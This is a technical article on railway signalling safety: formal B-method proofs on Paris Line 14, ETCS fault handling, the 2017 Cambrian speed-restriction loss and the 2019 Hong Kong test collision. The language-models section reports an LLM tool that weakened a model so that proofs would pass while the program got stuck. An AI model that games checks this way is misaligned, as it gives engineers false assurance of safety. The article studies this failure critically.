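The interlocking logic has a finite number of states because each variable takes discrete values, such as a route being set or not set. An engineer can therefore count the states, and a solver can analyse them. In the underlying electronics, however, voltages and frequencies vary continuously. A table of failure modes divides that continuous behaviour into a few named cases, and these did not include the oscillation.

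The interlocking moves a point or clears a signal only if a row of the table permits it, so the designers control everything the logic can do. Maintenance is outside their control, and in Washington a power setting changed during maintenance altered how the receiver behaved.

Equipment changes slowly and stays in service for decades, which gives engineers time to learn how it fails. The tables in EN 50129 draw on European railway experience as well as military and industrial data. But experience improves a list of failures only if someone investigates the odd cases, and the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains for at least 16 years before anyone investigated.

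Finally, railway control has a safe state, so designers do not have to work out a separate response to every fault. Train 214 reached that state when it lost its speed command and stopped, as it should have, but on a stretch of track where the system could not detect it.

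## Paris Métro Line 14: proving software against its specification

Line 14, whose project name was Météor, opened in October 1998 as the first fully automated line of the Paris Métro. It has no drivers, so a mistake in the train protection software could go unnoticed until it caused an accident. Engineers used the B method to write the program and its proof together, whereas the interlocking tools described above check an existing program.

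The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method. RATP came to it through SACEM, a system that went into service on the RER A suburban line in the late 1980s and contained the first safety-critical control software on French railways. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Abrial proposed writing SACEM's specification in mathematical form, which exposed major safety problems that other checks had missed. RATP then asked for the B method to be used on Line 14.

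### From a specification to code

A B development starts with an abstract machine, which describes what the software must do but not how. It has variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. A very small machine for reserving track might have one variable, *held*, which gives the set of sections that each train holds:

- Invariant: no two trains hold the same section. For any two different trains t and u, held(t) ∩ held(u) = ∅.
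- Start: no train holds any section.
- Operation reserve(t, s): if no train holds section s, add s to held(t). Otherwise, change nothing.

A software tool then generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the machine to be consistent. For the reserve operation, the main one is that if the invariant holds before a reservation, it also holds afterwards. Only held(t) changes, so for every other train u the engineer must prove

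(held(t) ∪ {s}) ∩ held(u) = ∅.

The left side has two parts. The first, held(t) ∩ held(u), is empty because the invariant held before. The second, {s} ∩ held(u), is empty because the operation has checked that no train holds s. If the engineer had forgotten that check, the proof would fail at the second part, which would show what was missing.

With 100 sections and five trains, each section is either free or held by one of the five trains, so there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or nearly 10⁷⁸. The two-line proof covers all of them, and it would cover any other number of trains and sections.

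The next step is refinement, which replaces the abstract description with something closer to a program. Suppose the computer stores an array, *owner*, containing for each section the number of the train that holds it, or 0 if it is free. A "gluing invariant" links the two descriptions: s is in held(t) if and only if owner(s) = t. The operation becomes

if owner(s) = 0 then owner(s) := t.

The engineer must now prove that the concrete operation does only what the abstract one allows. By the gluing invariant, owner(s) = 0 means that no train holds s, so the abstract operation would add s to held(t). Setting owner(s) to t makes the same change. The engineer need not reprove that trains never share a section, because that property carries over from the abstract machine. A large system goes through many such steps, until the description uses only constructs that a code generator can translate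 directly into a programming language (Ada, for Line 14).

### The figures

The Line 14 software locates trains, supervises their speed, calculates how far each may go, brakes them, and communicates with the interlocking and the platform doors. Siemens later used the same approach for Roissy VAL, the automatic shuttle at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport. The table combines figures from ter Beek and colleagues with the airport project's code count from *Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021), a presentation by the developers of Atelier B, the main B tool.

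| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | about 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved by hand | 8.1% (about 2,250) | 3.3% (about 1,440) |

For the proved software, both teams relied on the proofs instead of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. They tested only how the parts worked together and how the whole system behaved.

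*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), the engineers' own account, presents the project as a success. The engineers found no faults in the proved software in later testing, although the line had been open for less than a year when they published. The result is still impressive for software of that size, but most of the evidence comes from people who built the system or sell the method. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no published account of a railway project where formal methods failed, and suspect that such failures happened but were not publicised.

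According to Atelier B's breakdown of the airport project, proof took about 27% of the staff effort, and about 18% went on studying the requirements documents and asking questions about them, before or alongside any proof. Siemens later used the B method to build the control system for New York's Canarsie line and concluded that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional development.

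The proofs also depend on the prover. Engineers on the airport project added rules to help it, and a false rule could let it "prove" something untrue. They therefore had to validate 290 rules, 20 of them entirely by hand. *BARReL* (Bergeron and Trélat, 2026) describes a weakness in Atelier B itself. Some expressions have no value, such as the smallest element of an empty set. Atelier B checks for these in the engineer's source text, but not in every expression the engineer adds during an interactive proof, and in one example it accepted a contradictory statement. *BARReL* translates the obligations into Lean, a general proof assistant with a small trusted core, where such an expression can be written only with a proof that it has a value. The example does not show that any railway's proof is wrong, but an assessor could reasonably ask for the hand-guided proofs to be checked again.

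### Catching errors while the program runs

Like SACEM, Line 14 uses a coded processor to detect errors that a proof about the program does not prevent, such as a processor adding two numbers incorrectly or a memory cell changing its value.

Each number in memory has a code alongside it. The code is the number multiplied by a constant the designers choose, say 97, plus a signature specific to that variable. A speed of 20 with signature 12 has the code 97 × 20 + 12 = 1,952. An increase of 5 with signature 31 has the code 97 × 5 + 31 = 516. The processor adds the numbers to get 25 and separately adds the codes to get 2,468. Dividing 2,468 by 97 leaves the correct remainder of 43, the sum of the signatures 12 and 31.

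If a fault changes the code to 2,469, the remainder is 44. If the processor fetches the wrong variable, whose signature is 7 instead of 31, the remainder is 19. The code also includes a number that changes every cycle, so a value left over from an earlier cycle gives the wrong remainder.

The correct remainders depend on the program and not on the speeds, so a tool can work them out in advance. A separate fail-safe device compares them with the actual remainders and cuts off the computer's outputs if they differ, which stops the train. This is a form of reactive fail-safety. With the constant in the example, a random error would have about a 1 in 97 chance of going undetected, so real systems use a far larger one.

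The coded processor and the proof cover different failures. The processor's checks detect wrong calculations as the program runs, but not errors in the program's design. The proof detects those design errors but not wrong calculations. Neither can detect a mistake in the specification.

### A correct program with the wrong specification

An engineer could make such a mistake in the reservation machine by adding an operation release(t, s), which removes section s from held(t). Removing a section can never make two trains hold the same one, so the prover accepts the operation immediately. But if a train releases a section while its last carriage is still there, another train can reserve the section and collide with the first. The program still meets its specification, and every proof is valid, because the engineer never specified that a train must keep a section until it has left completely.

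The invariant describes reservations in the computer's memory, but passengers' safety depends on where the trains are. To connect the two, an engineer can add a variable for the sections that each train physically occupies and try to prove that every train is always within the sections it holds. This proof fails for the faulty release operation. It also needs assumptions about the physical world, for example that the measured position is accurate to within a stated distance and that a train does not split in two. Engineers must justify these assumptions by testing, maintenance or operating rules.

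Event-B, an extension of the B method, is designed for modelling whole systems. Ter Beek and colleagues describe several uses of it by CLEARSY, the French company that develops Atelier B. For New York's Flushing line, CLEARSY modelled train movements and points and proved that trains would not collide, go too fast or cross unlocked points. The work revealed assumptions about individual subsystems, which the engineers passed on to the people responsible for those subsystems. CLEARSY could reuse much of the model on a second New York project with a different interlocking. For Octys, a train control system used by RATP, the proofs helped the engineers find the smallest set of assumptions that guaranteed each safety property.

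Alstom's Urbalis 400 is the clearest example of why both kinds of proof are useful. Its developers had used the B method to prove that the software matched its specification, but that proof did not show that the specified algorithm kept trains apart. CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built an Event-B model that linked the trains' actual positions to the protected zones the software calculated around them.

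Some of this work now begins even earlier, with the requirements. *D30.4* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, formalises requirements for moving-block signalling, which spaces trains by their actual positions instead of by fixed sections. It includes abnormal situations and trains that join or split. A system-level proof still covers only the situations people thought to model. At Fort Totten, it would have made explicit the assumption that track circuits detect every train, but it could not have ensured that they did.

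### Checking the data

Like an interlocking, a train control program relies on data about each line, such as gradients, speed limits and the positions of signals. A proof of the program assumes that this data is correct.

In December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a set of points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, although the limit there was 100 km/h. The European Train Control System (ETCS) had shown the driver a limit of 170 km/h. French accident investigators traced this to a mistake in the system's data that the checks had missed.

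B works well for checking data because engineers can write each rule as a logical statement and let a solver look for violations. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, describe an early case, the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Siemens had proved the control software with B, but the proof relied on assumptions about the track layout. When used to check these assumptions, Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 properties. The researchers were able to check them with ProB, which searches for values that break a rule.

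RATP used to write a separate checking program for each line and had to rework it whenever the line or the system changed. With a general solver, engineers can change a rule without changing the program that applies it. Some projects also run a second, independent tool in case the first misses something. Formal data checking is now routine on metros and is spreading to main lines.

### What language models can do

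Writing formal rules takes time and specialist skill. Ferrari and Spoletini (2025) proposed that language models could help by turning written requirements into formal ones, explaining formal requirements in ordinary language, and interpreting verification results.

In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) report an attempt at CLEARSY to do this for ETCS data. They used Anthropic's model Claude to extract 147 rules from the European specifications and found that 43 could be checked against a model of the track. The others needed something else, such as a simulation of the on-board computer. By the time of the report, Claude had drafted 82 rules, including 22 of the 43. The other 60 covered engineering practice and data consistency.

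The engineers tested the first 42 rules on a track database in which they had planted errors. Seven rules found violations, all of which had been planted. Another 28 passed, and the remaining seven had nothing to check. The solver reports this last group separately so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

Claude also made mistakes that looked plausible. For example, it confused a position measured along one piece of track with a position on the whole network. It also got the scaling wrong in some early distance rules. One rule requires balises in the same group (transponders on the track that send data to passing trains) to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver stores distances in centimetres, so the rule must use 500. If it used 5, the solver would approve balises 5 centimetres apart, because it checks the data only against the rule as written. CLEARSY therefore has an engineer compare each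 rule with the original specification.

In the one detailed example Lecomte and Germain give of the safeguards working, the ETCS simulator rejected a scenario written by Claude because the file lacked the required checksums. This shows that the simulator rejects incomplete files, but it is little evidence that the process would catch a dangerous error. The results of the human review, which would be better evidence, are still to come.

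Other researchers have asked language models to write whole Event-B models. In *Event-B Agent* (2026), Wang, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-5 write models of 27 systems from written requirements and repair them using the provers' results. The provers accepted 97.9% of the proof obligations, and the models met 93.8% of the requirements, compared with 69.0% without such repairs. The systems were general algorithms and software, not railway designs.

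A later paper by much the same group, *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (2026), shows how such figures can mislead. When the same tool wrote a model of a sorting program, it could not prove one step, so it added a condition that allowed the step only if the numbers were already in the right order. The proof then succeeded, but the program got stuck on any other list. Across the 27 systems, the tool proved 94% of the requirements, against 78% for a simple method without proof feedback, but its models followed the expected sequence of events less closely (0.49 against 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match).

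A language model could "repair" the reservation machine in the same way, by letting a train reserve a section only when no other train holds anything. The invariant would hold, but only one train could move at a time. To address this, the researchers divide the proof into cases and check that together they cover every situation, so that the model cannot drop inconvenient cases. This raised the match with expected behaviour to 0.70. They used a small language model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a prover would still accept any it did make, because a prover checks only the properties it is given.

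Ter Beek and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work. A language model may draft requirements, suggest invariants and explain why a proof failed. The prover decides whether a proof is valid. Engineers decide whether the formal statement matches what the railway intended, and the supplier who signs the safety case remains responsible for the product. The prover's part is the easiest to rely on, while the engineers' judgement is less dependable because people tend to trust fluent text. Line 14's method was already most vulnerable to error at that step.

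### Why a neural network has nothing to refine from

A language model used in this way helps to write a specification. A neural network for detecting people on the track raises a different problem, because nobody can write a specification for it.

The main difficulty with camera images is that no short formula defines which grids of pixels show a person, at any distance, in any clothing, in rain or half hidden behind a post. The number of possible images matters less, since the reservation proof covered 10⁷⁸ arrangements using one short formula that defines which of them are acceptable. Without a comparable formula for images, there is no abstract machine and no proof obligation, so the code has nothing to refine.

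Engineers could still use B to prove that a program multiplies and adds the network's parameters correctly, but not that the parameters are suitable. Data checking doesn't help either, because a rule can require balises to be 5 metres apart, but no railway rule specifies what each network parameter should be. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation for the International Union of Railways, describes the resulting conflict with the standards, which require each piece of software to match its detailed specification, whereas the algorithm that a trained network uses is not known by design.

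*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) therefore applies the B method to a conventional program that checks a neural network's output, but does not prove the network itself.

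## The European Train Control System and the lost speed restrictions in Wales, 2017

The Line 14 proofs covered one supplier's software on one metro line. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a harder problem, because a train fitted by one manufacturer must run safely on track equipped by another. The suppliers therefore had to agree on how a train should behave in every situation they could think of, and publish the result.

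In ETCS Level 1, trains receive their instructions from balises. In Level 2, a control-centre computer called the radio block centre (RBC) sends each train a movement authority by radio. The authority permits the train to travel to a certain point and includes the speed limits and gradients on the way. The on-board computer shows the driver the maximum speed on a cab screen and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. A Level 2 line does not need lineside signals.

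In October 2017, an ETCS Level 2 line in Wales lost all seven of its temporary speed restrictions, and nothing warned the signallers or the drivers.

### Modes, transitions and default values

The on-board computer is always in one of just under twenty modes. The ETCS system requirements specification defines what the computer supervises in each mode and what it leaves to the driver. These are some of the main ones:

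| Mode | When it applies | What the equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| Full Supervision | The train has a movement authority and complete track data | Supervises speed and distance |
| On Sight | The track ahead may be occupied | Supervises a low speed while the driver looks out for obstacles |
| Staff Responsible | The train has no movement authority and moves on the signaller's permission | Supervises little more than a maximum speed |
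| Trip | The train has passed the end of its authority, or a similar condition applies | Applies the emergency brake until the train stops |
| System Failure | The computer has detected a fault in itself that affects safety | Keeps the emergency brake applied |
| Isolation | The driver has disconnected the equipment | Gives no protection |

The specification also has a table of the conditions that take the computer from each mode to each other mode. A blank cell means that no direct change is possible. Because two conditions can be true at once, each transition has a priority. If a train passes the end of its authority just as its computer detects an internal fault that affects safety, System Failure takes priority over Trip.

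Some modes are deliberately hard to leave. According to the European Railway Agency's *System Failure (SF)*, part of a handbook for drivers, the equipment leaves System Failure mode only when it is switched off or isolated. If the screen cannot show the System Failure symbol, the driver has to recognise the mode from other signs, such as a black or frozen screen, a lamp or a sound.

Some rules vary by country, such as the maximum speed in Staff Responsible mode. Trains receive these "national values" from trackside equipment and use defaults if they have no valid ones. Many defaults are cautious, such as the speed limits of 40 km/h in Staff Responsible and 30 km/h in On Sight. But by default a train does not react to radio silence, however long it lasts. Missing data therefore leads to a safe reaction only where the designers chose a restrictive default.

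### The core hazard and its permitted rate

*Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), by UNISIG, a consortium of signalling suppliers, contains the numerical targets. The targets rest on failure mode and effects analyses of the system's interfaces. Separate analyses cover the driver's screen, the connection to the train's brakes and controls, the transmission path, and the handover from one RBC to the next. Fault trees then combine the failures these analyses identify. A further UNISIG analysis (2023) examines the train connection in more detail.

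The outcome is a list of hazardous events, each with a code. For example, ODO-2 means the train's measuring equipment underestimates its speed. KERNEL-29 means the on-board computer fails to shorten a movement authority, and RBC-2 means the RBC sends an incorrect message that looks consistent. Each supplier must show how its equipment controls the events on the list and must add any that arise from its own design.

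Most of these events matter because they can lead to the core hazard, which UNISIG defines as "Exceedance of the safe speed or distance as advised to ETCS". A separate "auxiliary hazard" covers cases where ETCS has no information about safe speed and distance and misleads the driver in some other way.

The THR for the core hazard is 10⁻⁹ per hour for the on-board equipment and another 10⁻⁹ for the trackside equipment. Some of each allowance goes to the transmission of messages between the two:

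| | On board | Trackside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main functions | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Transmission | 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The trackside figure covers all the ETCS equipment that one train meets in a typical hour. On a high-speed line, UNISIG assumes this is 260 km of track and three RBCs. At the total permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 trains running continuously would meet the core hazard about once every 57 years.

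These rates leave out mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS does not aim to prevent. Where the analysis relies on a driver, UNISIG assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver fails at a simple action covered by training, and a 1 in 10 chance that the driver fails to notice ETCS behaving unexpectedly when this is clear but not obvious. UNISIG describes these probabilities as a compromise between national views, so they are closer to negotiated estimates than to measurements.

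The words "as advised to ETCS" also limit what the rates cover. If somebody gives the system the wrong speed limit and the train obeys it, the core hazard has not occurred. UNISIG treats the preparation of trackside data, including temporary speed restrictions, as outside ETCS, and requires only that its quality be appropriate to the required level of safety.

### How a train reacts to a fault it can detect

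Loss of radio contact is an example of a listed fault. The sequence below combines the specification with the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, another part of the drivers' handbook.

1. **Detection.** Radio messages carry a time stamp. The on-board computer checks the age of the last valid one against a limit set by the country's national values, except in places where the trackside has announced a gap in radio coverage.
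2. **Fault code.** When the limit expires, the computer registers an error. The specification has a numbered list of these, in which code 5 stands for a failure of the safe radio connection. The train can report this code to the RBC only after the radio link returns.
3. **Mode change and braking.** Another national value determines the reaction. A country can choose a trip, in which case the computer changes to Trip and applies the emergency brake. It can instead choose the ordinary service brake, which the computer releases when the train stops or a valid message arrives. The third option is no reaction.
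4. **Driver message.** If the computer brakes the train, the screen shows "Communication error". The driver then contacts the signaller.
5. **Restart.** After a trip, the signaller decides whether the train may move and under what restrictions. After service braking, if no new authority has arrived, the computer shortens the old one to the place where the train is standing. The driver needs the signaller's permission to go further.

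All this works because the computer is programmed to receive regular messages and can detect when they stop. It cannot detect a missing temporary speed restriction in the same way, because most stretches of track have none. The train receives the same movement authority whether there is no restriction or the RBC has lost it.

### The restart on 19 October 2017

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, where they divide for Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main-line tracks, chose them for the country's pilot installation of ETCS. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi STS, supplied the system, which came fully into service in March 2011. The account below comes from *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

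Two signallers in Machynlleth controlled the lines and entered temporary speed restrictions at a terminal connected to a server called GEST, from the French for "management of temporary signalling". GEST passed the restrictions to the RBC, which included them in movement authorities. In October 2017 seven were in force, all on the coast line to Pwllheli. Each slowed trains near a level crossing so that people would see the trains early enough to cross safely.

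Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a piece of track that it had already released and that the RBC had since given to another train. The RBC's programmers had not foreseen this situation, but they had provided a general response to such conflicts. The RBC restarted itself and gave no movement authorities to the three trains in the area until the restart was complete. Staff were used to these restarts, which happened 10 to 12 times a year.

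A restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the RBC, which stored them in volatile memory. The track layout and permanent speed limits survived because they were in non-volatile memory. GEST was supposed to detect the restart and send its own copy of the restrictions, but on this occasion it sent nothing. The signallers checked their screen, saw all seven restrictions and allowed normal running to resume at about 11:19 pm. The three trains, the last of the day, completed their journeys.

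### Why the screen showed the restrictions as loaded

The GEST server's program consisted of several parts running side by side, known as threads. Three of them matter here:

- The Supervision thread communicated with the signallers' terminal.
- The RBC communication thread exchanged data with the RBC.
- The Operation thread linked the other two. It passed restrictions to the RBC, compared the RBC's data with what the signallers had entered, and prepared the result for the screen.

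The two outer threads sent a message every half second to confirm that their connections were working, and an alarm went off if a connection failed. Nothing monitored the Operation thread. When it stopped, the outer threads kept sending these messages, so both the terminal and the RBC still appeared to have a working connection to the server.

The terminal's design hid the failure. The Operation thread sent restriction data to the terminal only when something had changed, so when no data arrived, the terminal kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. It marked each with a green flag, which was meant to show that the RBC held the correct data. The server should also have blocked the button for resuming service until the two sets of data matched, but the button stayed active because the thread had stopped.

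There were two small signs of the failure. In a normal restart the flags turned red, disappeared and came back green one at a time, but this time they all came back green at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. The server would also have shown an "unknown exception" message when the thread stopped, but only briefly, on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The user manual did not mention such messages.

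The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction twice, once by kilometre for the signallers and once by distance from a group of balises for the RBC. In RAIB's example, a restriction from 102.15 km to 102.80 km is also recorded as running from 350 metres before a balise group to 300 metres after it. The two records share an identity, such as TSR01. If a single character of the identity in one record changed, the Operation thread could no longer match the records, and in laboratory tests the thread then stopped.

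This would have happened before the restart. GEST had two servers, one active and one on standby, and a server read its stored database when it took over from the other. The thread could therefore have stopped some time earlier without affecting trains, because the RBC kept the correct restrictions in memory until it restarted. Data logs show that the previous restart, on 27 September, had reloaded them correctly, so any corruption must have happened in the 22 days between the two restarts.

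RAIB could not fully confirm this explanation, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while restoring the service. The repair attempts still produced strong evidence for it. One server showed the "unknown exception" message when the technician restarted it with a copy of the other's database, but it restarted normally after the technician cleared the database.

### The four trains

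The first train left at 7:17 the next morning. Three trains ran over the coast line without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth, the 8:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, approached a level crossing between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02. It was travelling at about 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but someone at a crossing who can see 100 metres along the track has 12 seconds to get clear of a train at 30 km/h and only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

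The driver noticed that the screen had not shown the restriction and reported it. A technician found that the RBC was not sending restrictions to any train. Several restarts failed to reload them, and signallers and drivers switched to verbal and written instructions. Eventually staff cleared the database and re-entered all the restrictions. A test train ran slowly along the line to confirm that they appeared in the cab, and normal service resumed at 3:50 pm.

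Drivers on the Cambrian lines must read a weekly notice of temporary speed restrictions and report any that their screen does not show. The restriction near Llanaber had been in force since 2014, so regular drivers already knew about it. Only one of four drivers reported it missing, whereas UNISIG assumes that nine in ten notice a discrepancy that is clear but not obvious. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result fits RAIB's concern that drivers come to trust the screen over their memory of the notice.

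### A SIL 4 function on a SIL 2 computer

Ansaldo STS had built the RBC to SIL 4 but GEST only to SIL 2. The 2005 version of UNISIG's requirements, which applied to the project, called for railway data of a quality "commensurate with the SIL 4 allocation to the ETCS equipment" and made no exception for temporary speed restrictions. RAIB concluded that the system as a whole had to enforce these restrictions to SIL 4.

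Ansaldo STS knew that GEST could not do this alone, so it added a check by the signallers. After each restart, the signallers compared the restrictions on the screen with a printed list before letting trains run.

UNISIG's figures suggest why such a check could look sufficient. A SIL 2 function may fail dangerously at a rate of just under 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose a signaller is as reliable at this check as UNISIG assumes a driver to be at a simple, familiar action, and misses an error once in 1,000 times. The rate of undetected failures is then

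10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which meets the SIL 4 target. But the calculation assumes that the screen is right when the upload is wrong. In GEST, the same thread handled both. When it stopped, a perfectly careful signaller would compare the printed list with an out-of-date screen, find that they matched and approve the restart. The factor of 10⁻³ becomes 1, and the rate goes back to 10⁻⁶. The lights and barriers at the level crossing described earlier depend on independence in the same way.

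According to RAIB, the supplier could have prevented the incident either by sending the RBC's data to the screen through a separate path or by monitoring the Operation thread and raising an alarm when it stopped.

### How the design passed its reviews

The supplier's hazard log for GEST had already covered a failure to load the correct restrictions or to display them, which led to a safety requirement that the data on the screen must always match the data in the RBC. However, the supplier missed that one stopped thread could cause both failures at once.

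The programmers did not receive the full meaning of the requirement. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the software, adapting an earlier product for the Madrid–Lerida high-speed line. One system requirement was that the RBC would send all its restrictions in cycles and that the screen would update continuously from them, but the software requirements had no corresponding item. Neither document specified that the screen's data had to take a different path from the upload, so the Spanish team probably did not know that this mattered.

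Testing should have exposed the problem. The records linked the safety requirement to test 27, which covered the terminal's display. But the test did not check that the screen would stay correct, or that signallers would get a warning if the software failed. Ansaldo STS also could not give RAIB any documented analysis of what a stopped thread would do. The paperwork linked the hazard to a requirement and the requirement to a test, so a reviewer could find the gap only by reading the test itself.

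GEST also lacked the generic product safety case that EN 50129 calls for as the first layer. Ansaldo STS had not written one because SNCF, the French railway buying GEST for the Paris to Strasbourg high-speed line, had not asked for it. For Wales, Ansaldo STS instead analysed the differences between the French and Welsh projects. Its safety report stated that the French version met its safety requirements and achieved SIL 2, but did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

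Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, had seen no independent assessment of the French version. It asked for one and raised an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. The review raised five points about GEST, all of which had since been settled. The assessor accepted this and closed its observation. If the observation had stayed open, Network Rail's review panel would have seen more clearly that the project was departing from the normal process.

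SNCF's line then went into service with a different design. Maintenance staff there entered the restrictions from a separate building, so after every restart the signallers would have had to ask them to check the data and unlock the RBC. To avoid this, the project moved the restrictions into the RBC's non-volatile memory and managed them to SIL 4. The change also happened to remove the weakness in GEST, since a restart no longer erased the restrictions. Neither Network Rail nor the assessor knew about it. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, even after the line opened, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

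The standards gave Network Rail, as the client, a large part in writing and reviewing the requirements. It countersigned the GEST safety report and brought in contractors and outside experts with ETCS experience. However, it did not ask its review groups or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically, and RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to do so itself. A separate body certified the system against European interoperability rules. It did not need to look at GEST in detail, because GEST was outside the part of ETCS that those rules define.

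Each organisation therefore had some reason to believe that another had covered the question. In a statement published with the report, Simon French, RAIB's Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, compared such systems to "black boxes" plugged together. Engineers may not know how a box bought off the shelf or imported from another project can fail, or how it will interact with the others.

### The recommendations and their closure

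Soon after the incident, Network Rail required staff to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart and confirm them with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second restart, during which staff checked the upload using a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. In March 2019, a software update removed the cause of the type of restart that occurred on 19 October.

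RAIB made five recommendations. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) shows how far they had got by June 2023:

| | Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network Rail | Adopt a mandatory safety procedure for its role as a client for safety-critical software | Closed |
| 2 | Hitachi STS | Review how it designs, checks and validates such software | Closed |
| 3 | Network Rail | Improve how it collects and shares lessons from software failures | Open |
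| 4 | Network Rail, with Hitachi STS | Save the data needed for an investigation before restoring service | Closed |
| 5 | Hitachi STS | Provide a SIL 4 technical solution that keeps restrictions correct after a restart | Open |

The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, closed three of RAIB's five recommendations after receiving a report that the work was complete, and proposed no further action unless that information became inaccurate. It used the same wording each time and named Network Rail as the company that reported, even for the second recommendation, which RAIB had addressed to Hitachi STS. RAIB recorded no concerns about any of the five. This record is weak evidence that a similar design would now fail its review. The fifth recommendation, the only one that called for a permanent repair of this fault, was still open more than five years after the incident, so the line was still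 relying on procedures to compensate for a weakness in the design.

### Was the method at fault?

Most of the fault lay in how people applied the method. The standards then in force already required designers to look for single failures that could defeat two protections at once. They also required tests for each safety requirement and a safety case for a reusable product. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness. The project in Wales had listed the hazard but failed to control it, whereas the engineers' analysis at Fort Totten had not included the oscillation that hid the train.

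The verification methods described earlier would also have suited this problem. A minimal model needs to record only whether the Operation thread is running, whether the RBC holds the restrictions and whether the screen shows them, which gives eight combinations. A model checker would quickly find the dangerous sequence, in which the thread stops, the RBC restarts and the screen still shows restrictions that the RBC no longer has. But the engineer would first have had to include the thread stopping in the model, and nobody on the project seems to have considered that it might.

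The method is weak at the boundary of the system. The THR applies to speeds and distances "as advised to ETCS", so the strictest analysis begins only after the data has arrived. GEST was outside that boundary and received less scrutiny, although a mistake there could be just as dangerous. UNISIG's current wording leaves more to each project's judgement than the 2005 version did, because it no longer names SIL 4 for this data. A project that interprets it loosely could repeat Ansaldo STS's argument.

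The other weakness concerns what happens after a system reaches its safe state. Restarting was a sensible reaction to a situation the RBC's programmers had not foreseen, and the RBC stopped issuing movement authorities. The danger came when it returned to service with no restrictions in its memory and treated the line as having none. A more cautious default would have been to impose a low speed everywhere until the RBC had received and confirmed a complete list of restrictions. Trains would then have run late after a failed upload, and the signallers would have known within minutes that something was wrong.

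## The Hong Kong test collision of 2019: failure after switching to a backup computer

In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two empty trains collided outside Central station in Hong Kong while staff were practising with a new signalling system. The staff had switched off two control computers to simulate a breakdown. A third computer took over and, like the Cambrian radio block centre after its restart, ran trains without some of the data it needed. The missing data was meant to stop two trains from using the same crossover (track that links two parallel lines) at once.

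The operator, MTR Corporation, had hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales in 2015 to replace the signalling on seven lines, starting with the Tsuen Wan Line. Instead of fixed sections, the new system uses moving-block signalling, which relies on the position and speed that trains report by radio. The main account of the accident is the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), the government's railway safety regulator.

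### Three computers for one stretch of line

The new system divides the line into two zones. Three computers, called zone controllers, serve each zone, but only one is in charge at a time:

| Computer | Role | Data it receives from the computer in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A, primary | Normally in charge | Not applicable |
| B, hot standby | Takes over if A fails | Everything, so that it always matches A |
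| C, warm standby | Takes over if A and B both fail | Part of the data, every tenth of a second |

Signalling systems usually have only A and B. MTR's contract also required C, so that trains could start running again sooner if A and B both failed. Thales had never supplied this arrangement before. C was in a different station and had its own power supply.

Physical separation does not protect against bad data. If a corrupted record crashes A, and B holds an exact copy, B may crash too. Copying the record to C could then crash C as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure (or common-mode failure) because a single cause defeats several items meant to back each other up.

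The contract therefore required the supplier to limit what C received. The design excluded six kinds of data, including the control of points and signals and the status of "conflict zones", places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. C had to re-create this data after taking over. Copying less data made C less likely to inherit a fault, but it also meant that C had to rebuild more data correctly before trains could move.

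### The software change of July 2017

In June 2017, the supplier discovered that its program did not follow this design and was copying everything to C. It changed the program the next month. From then on, C was supposed to rebuild the conflict zones in three steps:

1. Prepare an empty space in memory.
2. Collect changing data from the trackside equipment, such as which trains are using each zone and on which routes.
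3. Run a routine that combines this with fixed data from C's own database, such as each zone's identity and the number of paths through it.

Because of a programming error, the routine in the third step never ran. After a switch to C, the computer's memory therefore contained no conflict zone for the crossover at Central.

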